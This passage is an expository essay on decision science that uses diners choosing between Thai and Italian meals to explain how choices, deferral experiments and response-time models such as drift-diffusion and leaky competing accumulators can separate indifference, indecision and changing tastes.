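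The size of the probabilities can recover some of the lost information. Suppose Ines picks Italian with dessert over plain Italian 95% of the time, also picks it more often from the full menu, and still splits evenly between Thai and either Italian meal. She passes the indifference test but fails Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for experimentation. Her even splits would make Thai rank equally with both Italian meals, so the two Italian meals would have to rank equally with each other, and the 95% rules that out.

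Mara is a more serious problem. On a noodle night she orders Thai whether or not the Italian restaurant adds a dessert. On a pasta night she orders Italian and takes the dessert if there is one. Over many Fridays, her record on all four menus could match Ines's exactly, although Mara is never torn. Ok and Tserenjigmid do not study changing tastes as a motive, but they prove that a standard model in which utilities vary at random also satisfies their definition of lack of strict preference. The dessert test therefore separates Tom from Ines but not Ines from Mara. To tell those two apart, the app would need to know what Mara's cravings depend on, or have evidence other than her choices.

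Poor discrimination can have the same effect. Ok and Tserenjigmid use Duncan Luce's model, in which a person prefers one option to another only if the gap in utility exceeds a threshold δ. Suppose δ is 0.5, and a diner values plain Italian at 7.6, Thai at 8 and Italian with dessert at 8.4. He notices the 0.8 gap between the two Italian meals but not the 0.4 gap between Thai and either of them, so he chooses as Ines does.

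A second improvement would help to identify a diner with a fixed threshold. If he notices each of two successive improvements to the Italian meal, they together add more than 2δ to its utility. But if he has no preference between Thai and the original Italian meal, and none between Thai and the final one, both Italian meals must be within δ of Thai, and so within 2δ of each other. He can therefore still have no preference after one noticeable improvement, but not after two in a row, whereas Ines might still have none after several.

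It is harder still to show that someone is not torn. Tom's choices fit indifference, but they would also fit a person who could not compare Thai with plain Italian and preferred Italian with dessert to both. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, explains that any choices that fit a person who picks unbeaten options and is indifferent between some of them would fit equally well if every case of indifference were instead an inability to compare. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that Eliaz and Ok's condition on what counts as indifference places no further restriction on choices, so no choice could refute it. The condition is still a sensible convention for labelling pairs of options.

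The number of options also matters. Gerasimou calculated that there must be at least four for someone to satisfy Eliaz and Ok's condition while being indifferent between one pair and unable to rank another. An app that listed three meals could never show that Ines was undecided between dinners but indifferent between two brands of water.

### Letting people select several options, or none

Researchers can learn more by letting people do something other than pick one option. The 138 people who selected gift-card bundles in Gerasimou's experiment were half of the participants in a larger study. Another 135 people saw the same fifty menus with the added option "I'm not choosing now".

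Everyone began with £2.40, and delaying on the menu that counted for real cost 30p. Anyone who had delayed then chose a bundle from that menu and kept £2.10. Anyone who had selected some of the bundles and then switched to one they had rejected kept only £1.20. Delaying brought no new information about the gift cards.

This option makes it possible to test the model Gerasimou calls dominant choice, in which a person defers unless one option is at least as good as all the others. If she is indifferent between two bundles, she selects both when they are the only ones available. If she cannot compare them, she never selects either when the other is available. Replacing indifference with an inability to compare therefore changes what she does, unlike in the model of unbeaten options.

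Gerasimou compared each participant's choices with three models and counted a model as a good fit if it mispredicted the equivalent of at most five of the fifty decisions.

| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could delay (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete ranking, picks any unbeaten option | 16 | 7 |
| Incomplete ranking, defers without a best option | 0 | 37 |
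| None of the three | 61 | 61 |

Good fits are unlikely to be luck, because among 10,000 simulated participants who chose at random, even the closest to any model was about 14 decisions away. For 30 of the 37 people in the third row, the best-fitting preferences included both indifference and indecision, so one person can have both. In a summary published with the data under the same title, Gerasimou (2026) reports overall shares of 33% for complete rankings and 22% for incomplete ones. These shares evidently depend on the method, since in an earlier analysis Gerasimou counted 100 of those who had to choose, rather than 61, as roughly consistent with a complete ranking.

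A complete ranking was the best fit for 44% of people who had to choose and 22% of those who could delay. The two groups took part at different times but came from the same pool of participants, and it is hard to see why twice as many people in one group would have had complete preferences. More likely, some people look decisive only because they cannot delay, and a record of dinners has the same bias if the diner has to eat.

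The comparison also addresses the earlier concern that torn participants might select everything. People selected everything on about 8.5% of menus when they had to choose and on 6.9% when they could delay. Some people who select everything may therefore be avoiding a hard choice, but the difference is small, so most probably have another reason.

An assistant could not rely on these labels for individuals. Gerasimou split each person's decisions into two halves. Of the 74 people who could delay and whose decisions a model explained well, only 15 had the same best-fitting model in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from an incomplete ranking to a complete one. They may have worked out what they liked as they went along, or 25 decisions may be too few to classify anyone.

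### Do people who defer also call themselves indecisive?

None of this shows that the people who deferred felt torn. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, where they added a personality questionnaire to two experiments on choosing headsets. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The analysis covers 128 people who had to choose and 154 who could defer for £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second.

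About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. For 81% of them, an incomplete ranking with deferral explained their decisions better than a complete ranking did, and for 30% it explained every decision.

Choices were fully consistent for 57% of the people who had to choose and 71% of those who could defer. But people who defer make fewer choices that could contradict each other. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus. The corrected figures were 57% and 61%, which reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to 4.

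The questionnaire had 22 statements, such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision", and produced a score from 0 to 1. Among participants who could defer, those who did averaged 0.435 and the rest averaged 0.360. The researchers then compared the most decisive third of participants with the most indecisive third.

| Share with fully consistent choices | Most decisive third | Most indecisive third |
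|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

Having to choose seems to have reduced consistency mainly among people who described themselves as indecisive. Contradictory choices could therefore indicate indecision in a record with no deferrals. But the link between the questionnaire and the models is weaker. People whose decisions best fit an incomplete ranking scored 0.42 on the questionnaire, compared with 0.37 for those who best fit a complete one, a gap that could easily be chance. The questionnaire also asks about general habits, and somebody who usually finds decisions hard may have found it easy to choose between the headsets.

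Deferral had other causes too. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, and 58 people paid to defer on at least one of those. They cannot have been undecided between headsets when there was only one, but some may have misunderstood the task or not wanted that headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people because their other deferrals were hard to interpret, and report that the main results hold when they are included.

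Menus with one option could help an assistant tell indecision from a lack of good options. Gerasimou's 2016 paper models deferral from indecision separately from deferral because nothing is good enough. Suppose Ines and Paul each have food at home and don't need to order. When two restaurants are open, neither of them orders. When only the Thai restaurant is open, Ines orders from it because she has nothing to compare it with, but Paul still doesn't order. An app that tracked both diners' choices would have evidence of indecision in Ines's record but not in Paul's.

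### What is the relation between options that a person cannot rank?

Suppose an assistant has established that Ines is neither indifferent nor changing her tastes. Philosophers disagree about what is true of her two dinners.

One view is that she does not know enough to tell whether Thai or Italian is better for her, or whether they are exactly equal. Sen called incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from unresolved conflicts of value. The headset experiments offer some evidence about which kind is more common. People who deferred could try the headsets before their final choice in the first experiment, but learned nothing new in the second. If they deferred mainly to get information, they should have deferred less in the second experiment. They deferred on 4.8 menus on average, compared with 3.8 in the first, though the difference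 could be chance. Deferring also cost less in the second experiment, which makes the comparison less clear.

Some participants seem to have learned about their own preferences. Among those who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Deferrals did not become noticeably rarer over the session, so going through the menus doesn't seem to have made people more ready to choose.

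A second view is that neither dinner is better and they are not equal either, so there is nothing further to know. The philosopher Joseph Raz took the small-improvement pattern as the mark of such cases, because if Thai and plain Italian were equally good, any improvement to the Italian meal would make it better than the Thai one. Ruth Chang answered those who suspect ignorance with the example of a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, finds neither better, and still does not prefer a slightly more fragrant coffee to the tea. It is hard to say what information she lacks, since the question is which drink tastes better to her and she has just tasted both.

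Chang nevertheless denies that such options are incomparable. She holds that they stand in a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument, applied to dinner, starts with an Italian meal so bad that Thai is clearly better. We then improve the Italian meal in tiny steps until we reach the one Ines struggles with. Chang claims that one tiny step cannot turn two comparable meals into incomparable ones, so the meals must still be comparable at the end. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she concludes that they are on a par.

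Critics reply that this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. If the reasoning fails for heaps, it may also fail for meals. Others, such as John Broome, think that in many of these cases it is vague whether one option is better.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, question how much the small-improvement pattern proves in the first place. They derive the conditions of rationality under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and find that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally. Ines can have a gap in her preferences and still have a sensible way to order dinner, such as never taking a meal that is worse than another on the menu.

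The dispute affects what help would be useful. Gerasimou gives the example of a community leader choosing between planting trees and building a playground. If residents are indifferent, the leader can decide at once, but if they are indecisive, it may be better to wait and inform them. That advice assumes the residents lack information. If Ines's two dinners are incomparable or on a par, she will not learn which is better from a longer list of ingredients, and reading it may only prolong her bad half-hour.

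Incomparability and parity may also call for different help. If the options are incomparable and reasons run out, an assistant could flip a coin for Ines without overriding any judgement of hers. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can settle the matter by committing herself to one of them, and that doing so is part of shaping who she is. That description seems too grand for ordering noodles, but if Ines were torn between two careers, an assistant that flipped a coin would take from her a chance to commit herself that mattered. The assistant could not tell from her choices which view was right, because an even split that persists after one option is slightly improved is compatible with both.

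Even when choices show that preferences are incomplete, they give only a range of relative values, though an assistant might want a single number. Suppose Ines keeps splitting her orders until the Italian restaurant offers more than £3 off or the Thai restaurant offers more than £2 off. Thai is then worth somewhere between £2 less and £3 more to her than Italian, and nothing she does narrows the range further. For Tom, the range is zero. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that any method for turning such ranges into a complete ranking of people's well-being involves a value judgement. An assistant that used the midpoint would value Thai at 50p more than Italian for Ines, but the choice of the midpoint would be the assistant's.

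## What does the drift-diffusion model predict for each case?

An app could not tell Ines, who is torn, from Mara, whose tastes change, by their choices alone. Recording how long each order takes gives the app more evidence, but interpreting those times requires a theory of what produces them. The most widely used theory is the drift-diffusion model. Strzalecki (2023) recounts in *Sequential Evidence Accumulation* that the model grew out of Abraham Wald's work on when a statistician should stop collecting data, and that psychologists adopted it in the 1960s and 1970s to study perception and memory.

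### How the model works

Imagine a diner who keeps a running total of evidence, starting from zero. Evidence for the Thai meal moves the total up and evidence for the Italian meal moves it down. After time t the total is

W(t) = vt + B(t)

Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up. Researchers usually take it to be the difference in value between the options. B(t) is random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of √t. The diner orders Thai when the total reaches +b and Italian when it reaches −b, where b is the decision boundary, the amount of evidence she requires.

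Waiting helps because the accumulated drift grows faster than the noise. Suppose v is 0.5, so Thai is better. If the diner had to choose after one unit of time, she would choose wrongly 31% of the time, because the total would be below zero. After four units she would choose wrongly 16% of the time, and after sixteen only 2%.

The response time an app records also includes the time to read the screen and tap a button. The model adds this as a separate amount, usually called non-decision time. Doubling the drift, the boundary and the noise together does not change the model's predictions, so the unit of evidence is arbitrary and the noise can be fixed at 1.

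With these conventions, the probability of choosing Thai is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

and the mean decision time is

(b / v) tanh(bv)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. The second formula follows from the first. The average total at the moment of choice must equal the drift multiplied by the mean time. It must also equal b(2P − 1), because the total is +b with probability P and −b otherwise. The first formula makes 2P − 1 equal to tanh(bv), and dividing by v gives the mean time. When v is close to zero, tanh(bv) is almost exactly bv, so the mean time becomes b².

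| Drift (b = 1) | Chooses Thai | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

Choices are therefore slowest and least consistent when the options are equally good.

### What time adds to a record of choices

If the drift equals the difference in utility, the formula for P is the softmax formula with τ = 1/(2b). Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that the drift-diffusion model reduces to this logit model when one ignores response times. On this account, a person's choices are noisy because they decide on little evidence.

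Response times can then distinguish a weak preference from a strong but noisy one, which choices alone cannot. For example, two diners might both order Thai 73% of the time, one with τ at 1 and the other with τ at 10. The first has a boundary of 0.5 and takes 0.23 units of time on average, while the second has a boundary of 0.05 and decides a hundred times faster. More generally, if we score each Thai order as +1 and each Italian order as −1, the average score divided by the average decision time equals v/b. The choice probability gives the product of b and v, so we can calculate b and v from the two figures.

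This works poorly for people who barely deliberate. With a boundary of 0.05, the mean decision time is 0.0025 for someone with no preference and only 0.3% shorter for someone who prefers Thai by 2 units. The noise carries both to a boundary before the drift has much effect.

### Varying tastes or near-equal values?

Suppose Mara's drift is +2 on noodle nights and −2 on pasta nights, and each kind of night is equally common. With a boundary of 1, she orders what she is in the mood for 98% of the time. Over many Fridays her orders split evenly, and she takes 0.48 units of time on average to decide. Someone with the same boundary and a drift of zero also splits evenly but takes 1.0 units on average.

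Twenty Fridays would usually be enough to tell these two diners apart. The average of twenty decision times would typically be within about 0.07 of 0.48 for Mara and within about 0.18 of 1.0 for the other diner. Non-decision time would make the gap look smaller, though. If reading and tapping took 2 units, the recorded averages would be 2.48 and 3.0, and any variation in reading speed would make them harder to tell apart.

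The comparison also depends on both diners having the same boundary. A diner with no preference and a boundary of 0.69 would split their choices evenly and take 0.48 on average, just as Mara does. An app that fitted a single drift to all of Mara's Fridays would describe her as a slightly hasty person with no preference. The standard deviation of their times would differ a little, at 0.32 for Mara and 0.39 for the other diner, but twenty orders would be too few to show this reliably.

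In principle, a long enough record could separate them. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study a similar problem in the data that companies use to train language models. Many anonymous people each compare two answers, and their drifts differ. Choices alone are not enough to estimate the group's average drift, but choices and response times together are enough if everyone has the same boundary. The method estimates the boundary from how rare very fast decisions are. They are rarer when the boundary is farther away, because the total has had almost no time to drift and can only get that far through an unusual run of noise. The same mathematics applies to one person whose drift changes from week to week. For Mara, it would recover a boundary of 1, and her short response times would then show that she usually had a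 clear preference.

Such an estimate needs many decisions. Non-decision time would also distort it by removing the very fast responses on which it depends, although Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction. They estimate the average drift, which is zero for both Mara and Tom, so an assistant that learned only this average could not tell them apart.

### What the boundary can hide

Tom orders in seconds although he has no preference. The model can account for this with a low boundary, and Ines can have a high one. The table below shows one possible set of numbers for the four diners.

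| Diner | Drift | Boundary | Orders Thai | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | +2 or −2 | 1 | 50% | 0.48 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ines | 0 | 2 | 50% | 4.00 |
| Paul | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

Tom is now faster than Mara, so speed alone doesn't show that someone has a clear preference. Ines takes sixteen times as long as Tom because the mean time grows with the square of the boundary. A high boundary means only that a person requires a lot of evidence, and they may have calm reasons for this without agonising over the choice.

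One reason is that more is at stake. Suppose a person believes that evidence will drift at speed 1 towards the better option. Each unit of time costs her c, and choosing the worse option costs her D. The boundary that minimises her expected losses then satisfies

sinh(2b) + 2b = D / c

where sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. A boundary of 0.5 is best when a mistake costs about as much as 2.2 units of time, and a boundary of 2 is best when it costs about as much as 31. Tom might have a boundary of 0.5 when he orders dinner and 2 when he chooses between two equally good flats, without feeling torn in either case. He would also have a higher boundary if his time were cheap, for instance if he were ordering from a train with nothing else to do.

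We can check whether a high boundary explains Ines's behaviour by making one option slightly better. Suppose the Italian restaurant adds its free dessert, and this moves the drift from zero to 0.5 in favour of Italian. A quick diner with a boundary of 0.5 would then order Italian 62% of the time. A slower, more careful diner with a boundary of 2 would order it 88% of the time, because someone who gathers more evidence is better at detecting a small advantage. If Ines still splits her orders evenly, as she did when we compared her choices across menus, a high boundary is the wrong explanation. Long decision times combined with indifference to small improvements would be much better evidence of conflict than long times alone.

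This mismatch arises because the basic model assigns one number, the drift, to each pair of options. A drift of zero means the options are equally good on balance, so improving either one must change the drift. No value of the drift represents a pair that a person cannot rank.

### When a long delay is itself informative

In the basic model, the boundary stays in the same place however long the decision takes, so slow choices should be just as accurate as fast ones. The diner has gathered the same amount of evidence whenever she stops. But in many experiments, slower choices are less accurate, meaning that people less often choose the option they had rated more highly beforehand. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) note that researchers have dealt with this by letting features of the model, such as the drift, vary at random between decisions.

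In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) offer an explanation based on what people know when they start. They first prove that, for a given pair of options, accuracy falls over time if and only if the boundary falls. With noise fixed at 1, the odds of a correct choice at time t are exp(2v·b(t)) to 1. If v is 1 and the boundary is 1/(1 + t), a choice is correct 88% of the time when made almost immediately, 73% after one unit of time, and 62% after three.

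They then ask when a falling boundary would be sensible. A constant boundary is the best policy for someone who knows how much better one option is than the other but not which one is better. Suppose she has deliberated for a long time and her total is still near zero. She knows the options differ, so, as Strzalecki puts it, she thinks "the signal must have been noisy". She is in the same position as when she started, so she keeps the same boundary.

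Most people choosing dinner don't know in advance how large the difference is. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki model such a person as having a normally distributed belief about the value of each option, with initial variance σ₀². If the noise in her evidence about each option has size α, the variance after time t is

σₜ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + t/α²)

With σ₀ and α both equal to 1, the variance is 1 at the start, 0.5 after one unit of time and 0.25 after three. It falls at this rate whatever evidence she receives. If her total is still near zero after a long time, she concludes that the options are about equally good and that it isn't worth deliberating any longer.

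The boundary falls in this model because each new piece of evidence changes her beliefs less than the one before, and because a long delay suggests that little depends on the choice. In the long run, the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In related models, where a person knows how much the options differ but not how informative the evidence is, only the first reason applies, and the boundary shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t.

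Fudenberg and colleagues tested the idea on data from 39 hungry people who chose between snacks they had already rated. They fitted each person with a boundary of the form 1/(g + ht), which is constant when h is zero. For 36 of the 39, h was reliably above zero, meaning the boundary fell over time. The direct evidence is weaker. Only 12 people showed a detectable difference in speed between correct and incorrect choices, though all 12 were faster when they were correct. The researchers also prove that any boundary can be optimal if the penalty for taking longer changes in the right way during the decision, so a falling boundary does not by itself show that someone is deliberating sensibly.

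The fitted penalties for time spent deciding also varied widely between people and accounted for much of the difference in average speed, so a diner who is slow to choose may just have time to spare.

This model helps explain why Tom is quick. People take longer over near-ties because they do not know at the outset that the options are so close. Strzalecki observes that someone who already knew she was indifferent could toss a coin and spend no time deciding. After many Fridays, Tom knows there is nothing left to find out, so he can reasonably stop at once.

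By the same reasoning, Ines should have become quick too. She has ordered from both restaurants as often as Tom, and if she were learning how much she liked each meal, she should know by now that neither is clearly better. Yet she still spends half an hour deciding. Perhaps her circumstances change enough each week to make it a new choice, for instance if her doctor keeps revising her diet. Otherwise, she probably isn't spending that time working out which meal she would enjoy more. We may therefore learn more from how quickly a person decides the twentieth time than from how quickly she decides the first time.

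An assistant should also be careful about comparing times across different kinds of decision. Fudenberg and colleagues expect a person to take longer to choose between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in utility is the same, because she is less certain beforehand how good each house will be. They think their model applies even to lengthy decisions such as choosing a flat to rent, but their data come from choices that took a few seconds. Applying the model to Ines's half-hour is a considerable extrapolation from those data, and she may have spent some of that time answering a message or looking in the fridge.

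### Two excellent dinners or two awful ones

With falling boundaries, the model still makes the same prediction for Paul as for Tom, because both have zero drift and overall value does not enter this model either. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that in their version only the expected difference between the options matters, not how good they are. This is because the model subtracts a fixed amount for each second of delay. They suspect that people would decide sooner between two good options if delay instead made the reward less valuable, as it does when dinner arrives later. Tom would then have a reason to decide quickly that Paul lacks.

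Experiments suggest that the overall value of the options does affect the speed of choice. Pirrone, Azab and Hayden (2018), in *Evidence for the speed-value trade-off*, report that rhesus monkeys chose faster between two equally valuable rewards when both were large, and that people making perceptual judgements showed the same pattern. According to *Explicit value cues and response caution in value-based decisions*, competing explanations treat the effect as sensible behaviour, as a by-product of how the mind compares options, or as an artefact.

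One way to build overall value into the model is to stop treating evidence for one option as evidence against the other. In a race model, evidence for each option accumulates separately, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Heathcote and Matzke describe the drift-diffusion model as a special case of a race model. In this case, every gain for one option is an equal loss for the other, so only the difference in evidence matters.

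### Evidence that leaks and competes

The leaky competing accumulator lies between a race and a tug of war. *Disentangling Decision Models* (2014) credits it to work by Marius Usher and James McClelland in 2001. Leng, Frömer and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice’s competitive edge*, use a version in which the evidence yᵢ for option i changes according to

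dyᵢ = (−k yᵢ − km Σⱼ yⱼ + gVᵢ) dt + noise

where the sum covers all the other options. Vᵢ is the value of the option and g is how strongly that value feeds in. The term −k yᵢ is the leak, which makes old evidence fade. The term with m is mutual inhibition, which means that evidence for one option suppresses the others. The person chooses the first option whose evidence reaches a threshold a. Unlike the drift-diffusion model, this one works for any number of options.

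With two options, we can see what the model adds by looking at the difference between them and their sum. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(y₁ − y₂) = [k(m − 1)(y₁ − y₂) + g(V₁ − V₂)] dt + noise

When m is 1, the first term disappears, and the difference behaves exactly like the running total in the drift-diffusion model. But the sum now matters as well. It rises until the leak and the inhibition balance the input, and then stays around

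g(V₁ + V₂) / (k(1 + m))

So better options raise the evidence for both, and the leading one needs less of an advantage to reach the threshold.

Suppose k, m and g are all 1 and the threshold is 5. Tom values both restaurants at 8 and his friend values both at 6, so the evidence for each restaurant settles at about 4 for Tom and about 3 for his friend. If the sum of the evidence stays the same, one option reaches 5 when the difference between the two grows to 2 for Tom and 4 for his friend. If the noise in the difference has a size of 1 and we ignore noise in the sum, this takes Tom about 4 units of time and his friend about 16. Tom is faster because his options are better, even though neither man prefers one restaurant to the other and both have the same threshold.

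Tom's friend differed from him only in having worse restaurants to choose from. But anyone who fitted a drift-diffusion model to these times would estimate a boundary of 2 for Tom and 4 for his friend, and so conclude that the friend was more cautious.

Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, found that published results may contain errors of this kind. In an earlier study, 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two bundles of symbols worth known amounts of money. A drift-diffusion model fitted to their choices suggested that they lowered their boundary when the bundles were close in value, apparently to make sure they answered in time. Ritz and colleagues show that the pattern could also come from flaws in the task, from boundaries that fall over time on every trial, or from leaky, competing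 evidence with no adjustment for difficulty. A leaky competing accumulator with eight parameters fitted the group's behaviour better than the best drift-diffusion model they tried, which had fourteen. An assistant that inferred caution or hesitation from a fitted boundary could make the same mistake about a user.

### Why Leng and colleagues argue for partial competition

Leng and colleagues argue that choosing is burdensome because it means giving up the other options, so changing how strongly options compete should change how people choose. They asked 82 people to pick their favourite from sets of four products. On half the trials, participants could take only their favourite. On the other half, they still had to pick a favourite first, but could then take as many of the remaining products as they liked.

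Participants made that first choice faster when they could make more choices afterward, averaging 2.57 seconds instead of 2.87. They were only slightly less accurate, picking their highest-rated product 47% of the time instead of 49%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

A lower threshold could also make people faster, so the researchers simulated both explanations. Lowering the threshold changed the effects of both overall value and relative value on speed, whereas weakening the inhibition mainly changed the effect of overall value. In the formula for the sum, a smaller m means that each extra unit of value adds more to the evidence for every option, which may explain this difference. The participants' behaviour matched weaker inhibition. When they could take several products, their speed depended more strongly on overall value, while the effect of relative value did not change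 noticeably.

In another experiment, 85 people could take only one product per trial, but on some trials they had just three seconds to decide. The deadline cut their average decision time from 2.66 to 1.73 seconds and weakened the effects of overall and relative value by the same amount, as a lower threshold would. Being able to take more than one product reduced the conflict that people reported, but the deadline did not.

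This suggests that Tom and Ines may differ in inhibition rather than in threshold. For Ines, the appeal of each meal counts heavily against the other, which slows her choice. Tom may feel that he can always have the other meal next Friday. Leng and colleagues speculate that real choices might become easier if people thought of the other options as available later, though they did not test this. If that is right, telling Ines to hurry would make her decision faster but no more pleasant, whereas reminding her that both restaurants will be open next week might make it both faster and more pleasant.

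The case for competition-only models is even weaker when people do not have to choose. Leng, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Tug-of-War* that a model with both independent and competing evidence can also describe how people judge a set of options as a whole, decide whether to choose now, and decide how many options to take. The basic drift-diffusion model has two boundaries, one for each meal, and its running total always reaches one of them eventually, so it has no outcome in which Ines closes the app without choosing.

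The richer model also calls for caution. *Disentangling Decision Models* notes that models with and without competition, and with and without leaks, can all fit most existing data reasonably well. Leng and colleagues also raise the possibility that competition arises earlier, when people turn the value of one option into evidence against another, rather than between the responses themselves. The decision would then be something like a tug of war again, though one whose strength can vary.

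The model is also hard to fit to one person. It has no simple formula for the probability of a given choice and response time, so Ritz and colleagues had to simulate it repeatedly. They fitted it to the pooled behaviour of the whole group. To estimate inhibition separately from the threshold, an assistant would need to see how someone's speed changes across many menus that differ in how good the options are and whether there is a clear favourite, and twenty orders from the same two restaurants don't have that variation.

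## How much do response times reveal about real preferences?

An app that cannot fit a detailed model of how Ines decides could still infer a strong preference from a quick choice, since the two generally go together. But people slow down for many other reasons, and a tendency that holds on average may be a poor guide to one person. Konovalov and Krajbich therefore tested whether response times can be used to rank individuals by their preferences and predict which choices they will later reverse.

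The researchers used three kinds of decision: between a sure amount of money and a gamble with an even chance of a gain or a loss, between $25 at once and a larger sum up to 200 days later, and between a fairer and a more selfish way to divide money with a stranger. They used each person's choices to estimate a number such as loss aversion, which is how heavily losses weigh compared with equal gains. They then checked how much of this information they could recover from response times.

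### Ranking people by how long they take

In the first question of the gambling task, all 61 people chose between nothing and an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as much as gains would be indifferent, because 1.6 × 7.50 is 12. Forty-four people declined the gamble, which implies that they weigh losses more heavily than that, but their answers alone can't rank them by loss aversion. Those who declined faster tended to be more loss-averse across all thirty questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted, but in so small a group it could be due to chance.

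Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences without looking at choices. A quick decision shows that someone had a clear preference but not what it was, but a second decision can show which option they preferred. Suppose a diner takes five seconds to choose between a Thai and an Italian restaurant, and we don't see her choice. The Thai restaurant then cuts its prices, and she takes eight seconds to choose again. She was probably leaning towards Italian, because the longer decision suggests that the discount brought the two options closer together.

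A simple method worked best when there were many decisions per person. The researchers took the slowest 10% of each person's decisions, calculated the preference that would make the two options in each decision equally good, and averaged the results. They used the slowest decisions because these happen almost only near indifference, while fast ones can happen at any strength of preference.

The table compares this method with a ranking based on four to ten questions that most people answered the same way. The last column shows how often people's choices matched their own estimated preferences in the faster and slower halves of their decisions.

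| Preference | Correlation, one-sided questions | Correlation, slowest 10% | Agreement, fast / slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.50 | 0.64 | 89% / 80% |
| Impatience | 0.59 | 0.71 | 79% / 71% |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.50 | 0.44 | 94% / 88% |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.84 | 0.56 | 96% / 90% |

A correlation of 0.71 means that response times alone accounted for about half of the variation in impatience between people, while a correlation of 0.44 means they accounted for about a fifth. These figures are impressive for data that contain no choices, but each person answered dozens or hundreds of similar questions, and the rankings from one-sided questions come from only 19 to 26 people per task.

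Two of the tasks presented every question twice. In the gambling task, people spent a median of 2.36 seconds on choices they later reversed and 1.40 seconds on those they repeated. In the waiting task, the figures were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. Slow choices were more likely to change even when the researchers controlled for how close the options were in estimated value. Still, the waiting task's gap of about a fifth of a second is too small for us to infer much about any single choice.

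### How people read each other's hesitation

People draw similar conclusions from watching one another. In *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021), 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between items in two bowls. The person reached for an item after three, five, seven or nine seconds, and participants rated how the person felt about the two items. Participants inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice. On a scale from 0 for neutral to 50 for a strong preference, the fitted rating fell from about 36 after three seconds to 19 after nine. About one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

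In a second experiment, 478 people saw someone pick A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine. They then guessed what the person would do if offered B and C. The person chose A both times, so the choices alone don't show which of the two they prefer, but the slower decision suggests that C was closer to A in value. Participants leaned towards C by 8 points on a scale where 50 points would mean near certainty. When B and C had each been chosen over A, participants leaned by 15 points towards the one chosen faster. When the choices alone showed which option the person preferred, they leaned by 22 to 25 points, so they treated speed as weaker evidence than choice.

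A quick decision can also mean that someone isn't trying very hard. In later experiments, Gates and colleagues described the chooser as either careful or distracted. Participants inferred a stronger preference when the chooser was careful, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, because someone who requires a lot of evidence can decide quickly only if the evidence is strong. The effect of this description depended on how the choice was presented. In a staged text-message conversation, where the reply came either two or nine seconds after "Hm", speed shifted ratings by 10.5 points and the description shifted them by 2.5. In written stories, speed shifted ratings by 4.8 points and the description by 9.0.

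These experiments measured what observers believe but could not show whether they were right, because the chooser's timing in the videos was set in advance. An assistant that copied human intuitions about hesitation would therefore need other evidence that they are accurate.

### When times settle what choices cannot

The estimates so far depend on assumptions about the noise in people's choices. In 2021, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved that response times can sometimes reveal a preference whatever form the noise takes. They assume that the gap in value between two options varies from one occasion to the next, in any pattern, and that a person chooses faster when the gap is larger. They treat the average gap as the person's underlying preference.

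Under these assumptions, counting choices can give the wrong answer. Suppose Mara prefers Thai by 1 unit on 60% of Fridays and Italian by 3 units on the other 40%. She orders Thai more often, but her average preference for Thai over Italian is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 units. If she could keep only one restaurant, she would be better off with the Italian one.

Write p(x) for the share of occasions on which someone chooses x, and Fₓ(t) for the share of those choices that she makes within time t. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed that x is at least as good as y for her if

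p(x) Fₓ(t) ≥ p(y) Fᵧ(t) for every t

In other words, whatever time limit we pick, she chooses x within it at least as often as she chooses y.

The proof is short. Let D be the gap in favour of x on a given occasion. Since larger gaps produce faster choices, she chooses x within time t only when D is above some size s, and y within time t only when D is below −s. The condition therefore means that gaps in favour of x are at least as common as gaps in favour of y, at every size. The average gap equals

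∫ [P(D > s) − P(D < −s)] ds, for s from 0 to infinity

and this cannot be negative if the difference in brackets never is.

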